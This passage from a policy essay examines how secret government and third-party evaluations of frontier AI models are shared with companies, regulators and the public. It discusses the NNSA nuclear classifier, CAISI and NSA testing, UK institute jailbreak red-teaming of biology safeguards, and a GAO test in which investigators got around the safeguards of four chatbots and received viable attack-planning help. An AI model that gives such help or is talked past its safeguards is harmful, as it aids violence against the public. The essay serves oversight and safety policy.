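Anthropic ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, a "limited amount" according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and some conversations about Middle East news set off false alarms. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), who did not know it was running. This is encouraging but anecdotal, and Anthropic's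 post gives no detection rate for real misuse.

A more serious limitation is that Anthropic built the test from material the NNSA was willing to share. Any route to a weapon that was too secret to include in the indicators is probably missing from the artificial prompts too, and the 94.8% figure is not evidence that the classifier would detect it. The NNSA could check this by running its classified prompts through a copy of the classifier in its secure cloud and giving Anthropic only the overall detection rate. Anthropic's post describes only the test with artificial prompts.

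Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier is needed. According to the institute's excerpt from the WIRED article, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

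Her argument is fairly strong if the aim is to keep Claude from repeating secrets. But a model might assemble something sensitive from public facts, as Howard Morland said he had done in his article on the hydrogen bomb. The classifier may also help Anthropic find users who are trying to build a weapon, whatever Claude knows. The NNSA's results would show whether Claude had ever given useful help, but they are secret, so outsiders cannot tell from the filter or the announcement whether the tests found a serious danger or nothing.

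### What each side still lacks

Secrecy also makes it harder for Anthropic to judge how dangerous its models are. One threshold in the Opus 4.5 system card is whether a model could raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. Most knowledge of such programmes is presumably in intelligence files. Anthropic writes that it has a limited understanding of the threat actors and the capabilities they would need, "partly because of information access restrictions". It concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than it wanted.

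Anthropic seems to give its testers more detail than it gets from them. In the Claude 4 card, the company says it withholds some weapons-related thresholds and results from the public but shares its complete assessment with its external red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners. If the NNSA is one of these partners, it can read Anthropic's full biology results, while Anthropic gets only summaries of the nuclear results.

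In system cards from early 2025, including the one for o3-mini, OpenAI said it had run its nuclear evaluations without access to classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon. It said a full assessment would require working with the Energy Department. OpenAI can publish scores from such tests, but they are weak evidence about whether a model can produce secret information. The NNSA's tests of Claude, whose results the public cannot see, are much better suited to answering that question.

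OpenAI may have learned more since then. In January 2025 it announced that its models would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear-weapons laboratory, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The company did not say whether those researchers would see the results of any dangerous-capability tests.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

Much government testing does not involve nuclear secrets, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the main US contact for it. On 5 May 2026, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced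 or no safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft and government scientists will develop shared datasets and workflows for testing Microsoft's models. Sharing a dataset lets Microsoft see exactly where its model failed. It also makes later scores on that dataset less trustworthy because the model could be trained on it, which is also why Northmere's trainers should not see the biology questions.

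CAISI draws on specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members in November 2024 came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members work together to develop tests, assess risks and conduct red-teaming.

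One agreement could therefore give Northmere access to virologists, weapons scientists and hackers from across the government. It could also give people in ten agencies access to the helpful-only N4 or its transcripts. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but a weapons transcript is dangerous even if it contains no trade secrets. NIST has not described how the taskforce decides which of its members may read a given result.

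When a finding is unclassified, CAISI can pass it on in full. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take control of the session. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day, which would have been very difficult if CAISI had sent only a high-level metric.

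The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, but NIST's announcement does not explain what a company would receive from such a test. System cards also reveal little about what companies receive. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.5 card that CAISI spent at least two or three days red-teaming the model to see whether it could suggest accurate biological protocols and creative ideas for threats. The card includes findings from a similar exercise with a private expert but none from CAISI's, though Anthropic may have received CAISI's findings privately.

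### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main role in cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

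The agencies must use the benchmark to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define that phrase or say who decides what is appropriate. Its final section creates no enforceable rights, so a company cannot insist on seeing its own model's score.

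Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licensing or approval scheme.

Early access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The insider-risk requirement is unusual because it seems to be mainly about the government's own people. Under NSPM-11, officials may help a company vet its staff, but here the company is lending officials an unreleased model, and the Teixeira case showed that a cleared person can leak. Northmere would want the NSA to keep a named list of users, log what they ask and delete its copy afterwards.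 The order doesn't specifically require any of these and leaves the details to the framework.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can decline to give access but cannot decline the designation. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes his complaint that the NSA relies on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right that the order gives companies no way to contest the result. But the order attaches no duty to the designation, so the harm would have to come from elsewhere, such as customers treating it as a warning. A company that joins the framework should at least learn whether its model qualifies, since that is one of the framework's purposes, but it might not learn why.

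Keeping such a benchmark secret makes sense. The order does not specify what the tests contain, but realistic ones might use unfixed flaws in software that agencies still run, or methods that the NSA itself uses. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data. Neither reason applies to a score alone, unless someone could infer from it which attacks the government fears most.

The order also creates a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with companies to confirm software flaws and distribute patches. If N4 found a flaw in water-plant software during a government test, officials could use the clearinghouse to send the details to the software's maker without telling Northmere how N4 had scored. The order sets up no comparable channel for a weakness in the AI model itself.

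### What is known of its operation since August

The government has not published the framework, and officials have given few details. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, and ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, which relies on reporting by Nextgov. ExecutiveGov adds that he did not confirm that any company had given the NSA an unreleased model. He also did not indicate whether the early-access arrangement was fully running. A few weeks earlier, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, had reported that the White House and companies were working on secret safety measures.

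Under one rule that did become public, the programme would exclude models whose weights anyone can download. The White House told leading developers this in August. The NSA can download and test such a model after its release. But a company can't add a filter to copies that other people already have, so a warning before release would be more useful for these models than for the ones the programme covers.

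Disputes between the government and a company can also interrupt testing. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military use of its technology, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using it, with up to six months to phase it out. Several agencies began removing Claude immediately, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. It is unclear whether the NNSA's safety tests counted as use under Trump's instruction.

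The break came later in some places than in others. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reports that parts of the NSA lost access in June, so they must still have been using the model that month. If an agency reports a weakness and then loses access to the model, it cannot check whether the company has fixed the weakness.

### The UK AI Security Institute

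The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same models, and companies have said that it gave them detailed findings. Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons evaluations of its own for Claude 4 and drew partly on analysis by the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor. According to Reuters, Microsoft signed an agreement with the UK institute similar to its agreement with CAISI.

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of this work in September 2025. The institute's testers looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the companies' safeguards against biological misuse. Both companies gave them helpful-only models and unreleased versions of their safeguards, and Anthropic let them see its classifiers' scores directly. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which its engineers used to fix faults and retrain filters. Anthropic said one of the jailbreaks the testers found led it to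 restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

This exchange was easier than the NNSA's because a jailbreak is a weakness in the company's own product. A tester can explain exactly how she disguised a question to get it past the filter, and demonstrate the trick with a harmless question, without revealing whether the model's answer about a weapon was correct. A nuclear tester could split her findings the same way, sending the company the method of getting past the filter and keeping the weapons details in the secure environment.

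The institute may withhold some findings from companies too, since it works with British defence and security agencies that have their own secrets. It has not published a rule on which findings it withholds from companies.

### Fixing a weakness the company may not see

Suppose the NNSA finds that one of N4's answers correctly explains a difficult step in making a nuclear weapon. If the agency showed Northmere the answer and called it dangerous, it would confirm that the answer was right. So the agency asks Northmere to block a broad subject instead.

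Northmere's safeguards engineer, like anyone working from an instruction written below a tear line, cannot tell whether the filter is too broad or too narrow. She can send the new version back to the NNSA and ask whether the weakness is still there, but even a yes or no reveals something about the weakness. Suppose it is in one of 1,000 narrow subjects. Northmere could block 500 of them and ask for a new test. The answer would show which half contained the weakness, and Northmere could split that half and ask again. After ten rounds it would have found the subject, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Northmere might not want to do this, but someone who stole the records of an ordinary series of fixes and retests could learn much the same thing.

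The agency can reduce this risk by limiting the number of rounds or by reporting one failure rate for many subjects. It may not need to be very strict, because a subject's name is usually much less sensitive than the details. The NNSA accepted some disclosure of this kind when it gave Anthropic the indicators and example prompts.

Hiding the exact prompts also has an advantage, because an engineer who sees the twelve questions that N4 answered badly may build a filter that stops only those twelve. With only a description of the subject, she has to look for a general fix, and the agency can reuse its questions to test it. The NNSA's method therefore seems good enough for building a filter, provided the agency retests the finished version against its secret prompts.

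This arrangement works much less well for deciding whether to release the model. The NNSA knows how serious the weakness is but has no general power to stop a release. Northmere's executive has that power, but he knows only that the agency has asked for a filter. He may reasonably assume that a request without reasons is routine, and he has a commercial motive to do so.

The government can sometimes compel a company to act, as it did with the export-control letter of 12 June, which did not specify the security concern. If officials knew of something worse than the jailbreak Anthropic had seen, the company could not have fixed it without being told what it was. If they knew of nothing worse, customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks over a fairly minor problem.

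An executive cleared to read the result would help, but he could not explain his reasons to uncleared colleagues or to most of the board. Northmere could also agree in advance to delay any release if the NNSA tested the final version and reported that a serious weakness remained. The company could keep that promise without seeing any secrets, but it would rely on officials whose mistakes it could not catch. It should therefore ask for a second cleared expert, from outside the team that ran the test, to review any finding that would stop a release.

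## What outside evaluators, regulators and the public may see

Outsiders other than government testers also want to see evaluation results. Companies invite private evaluators to test their models, and regulators can require certain documents. Everyone else depends on what companies and agencies choose to publish.

### Three levels of access for independent evaluators

An outside evaluator needs a way to use the model, information about it and enough time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers these three needs separately, then combines them into three access levels.

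| Level | Use of the model | What the company discloses about its own tests | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions; read the answers and the model's reasoning | Assertions, for example about conflicting results | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also train the model further and see how probable it found each word | A detailed description of its methods | A significant jump in ability |
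| 3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | A release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Even at level 1, evaluators would get a helpful-only model and could switch off its filters. An outside evaluator of Northmere's N4 could therefore produce a dangerous transcript herself but would have no right to read the company's. This restriction makes some sense, because Northmere's transcripts contain the virologists' corrections. But without them, she could not tell whether Northmere's testers had used the model badly. METR similarly had to rely on OpenAI's assertion that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

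The EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues adopt that minimum. Outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat one that failed. More documents would help little, because the evaluators would have no time to read them.

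The code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three levels are the researchers' own interpretation. They worked from public information, so some companies may already give more access than that information suggests. They think leading developers could provide level 2 access today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried level 3 access to a model whose weights were private.

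### Security at the evaluator's end

An outside evaluator's transcripts can be as dangerous as the company's, and she may keep them on less secure computers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies. Google supported the project.

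The Access–Risk Matrix is a table that rates each combination of access type and harm type as high, medium or low. The ability to change a model's internal workings is rated the most dangerous. Evaluation data and results are among the least dangerous overall. They rate high for accidental exposure, medium for helping someone bypass safeguards, and low for "weaponisation", meaning use of the model's abilities to cause real harm.

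That last rating seems too low for a weapons transcript. The matrix puts all evaluation data and results in one row, so a published score gets the same rating as a corrected answer about growing a pathogen. The researchers call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them, and splitting this row would be a good first revision.

Most of the gaps they report are in how companies grant and withdraw access. They found no shared international standard, and describe access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent. An evaluator who works for three developers may therefore have to follow three sets of rules for storing similar transcripts. Accounts may also stay open after a project ends.

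Trusted access has failed before. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the model's weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A transcript could leak in the same way.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that accounts expire automatically and that companies assess an evaluator's security before granting access. Evaluators should also have rules for storing, sending and retaining transcripts. These measures are cheap compared with a secure room, though a small non-profit might still struggle to meet a large company's standard. Each additional reader also adds to the risk of a leak. If five evaluation firms each let ten people read N4's transcripts, the invented 0.1% annual chance of a leak per reader would add up to about 5% a year.

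### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI, which he runs, would match the commitment. These evaluators should have nearly the same access as employees.

That description does not specify how much an evaluator may see, because employees' access varies widely. An evaluator with an ordinary Anthropic engineer's access might not be among the 200 or more people promised the full risk reports, while one with a biology tester's access could probably read the transcripts. Neither company appears to have published terms specifying which kind of employee is meant. It is also unclear whether embedded evaluators may publish a finding without the company's consent, what vetting they undergo, or whether nationality rules exclude some of them.

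Of an evaluator's rights, the right to publish matters most to people outside the company. An evaluator who can read everything but needs the company's permission to speak publicly is useful to executives, who may act on her advice, but she can do little more for the public than an employee could, because the company controls what she can tell them.

### What regulators receive and what companies may redact

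California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Neither requirement obliges them to hand over transcripts.

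New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let two state agencies read a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of the bill with wording from California's law, apparently including that law's grounds for redaction. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers covered by the act, which must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

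The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

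| Rule | Exact grounds for redacting what the company publishes |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | To protect the developer's "trade secrets" or "cybersecurity", "public safety" or "the national security of the United States", or "to comply with any federal or state law" |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed in 2025 | To "protect public safety to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks"; "protect trade secrets"; "prevent the release of confidential information as required by state or federal law"; "protect employee or customer privacy"; or "prevent the release of information otherwise controlled by state or federal law" |
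| EU code of practice | "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations" and "to protect sensitive commercial information" |

All three let a company withhold information to protect its business as well as the public. California also requires the company to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction is meant to protect, and to keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand that text in an investigation, but a reader who suspects a company of hiding an embarrassing result as a "trade secret" cannot.

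The AI Office sees much more than Californian officials do. A model report under the EU code must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office may ask for more. Northmere would therefore have to send the office a few of its biology transcripts, which officials could use to check the company's interpretation of a low score. The office would then hold dangerous transcripts from many companies, making it an attractive target for spies.

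None of these rules gives outsiders access to classified tests. If classified details reached a company, federal law would keep them out of a Californian report, and the national security exception would keep them out of a European one.

### How much published reports explain

A company can publish a long report and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biology benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the scores, how the scores compare with human performance, and how the company interpreted the results.

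Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. For example, a company earns half a point for publishing one test question with a sample answer, and a full point only if it also explains whether the question is typical. The company may black out the name of a pathogen. If a detail is too sensitive to publish at all, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

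In October 2025, three people who had helped write the standard used it to score reports that companies had published that spring. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then settled disagreements with the third and invited the companies to comment.

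Of the 23 criteria in the overall count, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. Individual tests scored worse than this combined count suggests.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

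Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. The test's creators later used a harder format, which they recommend, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

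None of the reports printed an example question, described elicitation fully or specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies have a security reason to withhold some details of elicitation, but disclosing which score would have worried them seems much less likely to help anyone make a weapon.

The study has limits. The researchers applied their own standard to three reports that are now old, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time. A high score would show only that a company had described its tests well, because a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it honestly.

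### What the US government has withheld

CAISI used to publish assessments of AI models, which gave outsiders something to compare with the companies' own claims. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing them while agencies carried out that month's executive order. This account comes from unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Officials also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

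According to the Hindustan Times version, some officials saw the instruction as part of a struggle over control of model testing. If they were right, the secrecy had less to do with hazardous details than with which agency was in charge. CAISI has since done some public work, including writing a chemistry test with Scale AI, but writing a test is different from assessing a particular model.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework by early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September that outsiders cannot tell what standards the government asks companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or confirm that a company took part. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His account is probably true, but outsiders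 cannot check it.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. Its argument is strong because it asked for testing rules rather than test results. A document explaining who may test a model, for how long and with what protections could be public even if every test question stayed classified.

### The November 2026 GAO report

In spring 2026, GAO, which works for Congress, tested four public chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling their developers. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb attack and two to one about damaging the electricity grid. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 16 October 2026 and released it to the public on 18 November.

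All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans, which GAO judged largely viable.

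FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO withheld the prompts and the attack "recipes". GAO also withheld which chatbot produced which result. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO was concerned that disclosure could help others reproduce the tests. That reason is convincing for withholding the prompts and recipes, but weaker for withholding which chatbot produced which result, since an attacker could try all four. Still, knowing which one gave the most useful answers would save an attacker time.

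The companies' objections show that outsiders can find weaknesses in an evaluation without seeing the hidden material. Anthropic argued that GAO had no comparison group using ordinary internet searches and so had not measured how much the chatbots helped. Anyone who read GAO's description of its method could have made that point. GAO agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons between the chatbots.

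OpenAI asked which details of the plans had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators, which a public reader could not determine without the transcripts. OpenAI could evidently see its own exchanges with the investigators, because it gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 earlier responses. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. No outsider has confirmed this, but GAO could rerun its prompts on the newer models and publish only the number of refusals.

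### Can anyone trust a test they cannot see?

Several critics, including Heidy Khlaaf, who called Anthropic's nuclear safeguards "security theater", say that outsiders cannot check a test they are not allowed to see. If a secret test finds nothing alarming, the model may be safe or the questions may have been poor. An agency could also exaggerate a danger to gain influence, and a company could do so to make its product seem powerful.

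McCaslin and colleagues give examples of companies abusing their control of the evidence about their own products. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. In both cases, people outside the company needed the data to discover the problem. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has falsified a weapons evaluation, but developers face similar commercial pressure.

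Developers and agencies reply that the details would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, accept that internal transcripts might reveal information about particular pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. A car's emissions data cannot help anyone build a weapon, so the Volkswagen comparison supports independent checking much better than it supports full publication.

What outside readers need to see depends on what they want to check. To judge a test's design, they mostly need the method, the number of questions, the human comparison and one example. To judge whether the company drew a reasonable conclusion, they need the thresholds it set in advance. A company can usually publish all of this safely. Readers need the transcripts only to check whether the model gave the reported answers and whether those answers were correct. Companies and agencies could therefore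 publish much of what they now withhold, as critics argue, though developers are right to restrict the transcripts.

Even a model's score on a nuclear capability evaluation can be sensitive. The public therefore has to rely on someone else's account of the results, and it matters a great deal who gives that account.

### Reviewers, delays and summaries

An independent reviewer with a clearance could read the secret material and publish an opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for the classified cyber benchmark. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the process, but the agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already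 have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not depend on AI companies for money.

The centres on the list depend on the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they might hesitate to criticise it. They would be good at catching technical errors but less convincing to someone who suspects the agency itself. A panel could reduce the problem by including a cleared university scientist with no defence contracts.

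An independent virologist would need only a contract to see Northmere's unclassified biology results. Her published statement should explain which transcripts she read, whether she chose them herself, who paid her and whether she agreed with the company. Readers would learn almost nothing if she wrote only that she had "reviewed" the evaluation.

Delayed release suits weaknesses that someone can fix. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers already allow for it, and GAO could name the chatbots once their developers had withdrawn the versions it tested. Delay does not help with a recipe for a weapon, which will work as well in ten years. Even a prompt that no longer works on one company's model may work on another's, or on an old model that people can still download.

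Publishing summaries is the easiest improvement. CAISI could release a page on each model with its overall finding, the kinds of tests it ran and how confident it was. The author of a summary could misrepresent the results, so a summary works best when an outside reviewer has compared it with the full results.

### Channels for employees who report concerns

An employee who has read the evaluation transcripts may be the only one who can tell that a published summary is misleading. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A warning like this reaches many people, but they cannot check it. An employee with specific evidence needs a way to report it without publishing a dangerous document.

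Senate Bill 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and inform directors and senior officers at least quarterly.

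The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Northmere's biology tester would qualify. A salesperson who came across the memo probably would not, and the outside virologist, as a contractor, seems to have no protection. The law also does not protect someone who gives a transcript to a journalist. That is reasonable for the transcript itself, but it could deter an employee from telling a reporter that the company had ignored it.

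The European Commission's AI Office has run a secure reporting tool since November 2025, which could suit an employee who thinks a company's model report is wrong. The Office's staff may already have the full report and some sample transcripts, so they could check the complaint against them. California officials would usually have to ask the company for the documents first.

If the result is classified, a cleared employee must report through a federal channel, such as an agency's inspector general, and cannot take the details to a state official. The inspector general can read the classified material but may know little about AI. Northmere's security officer should explain this channel when briefing employees on what they must keep secret, so that they know about it before they need it.
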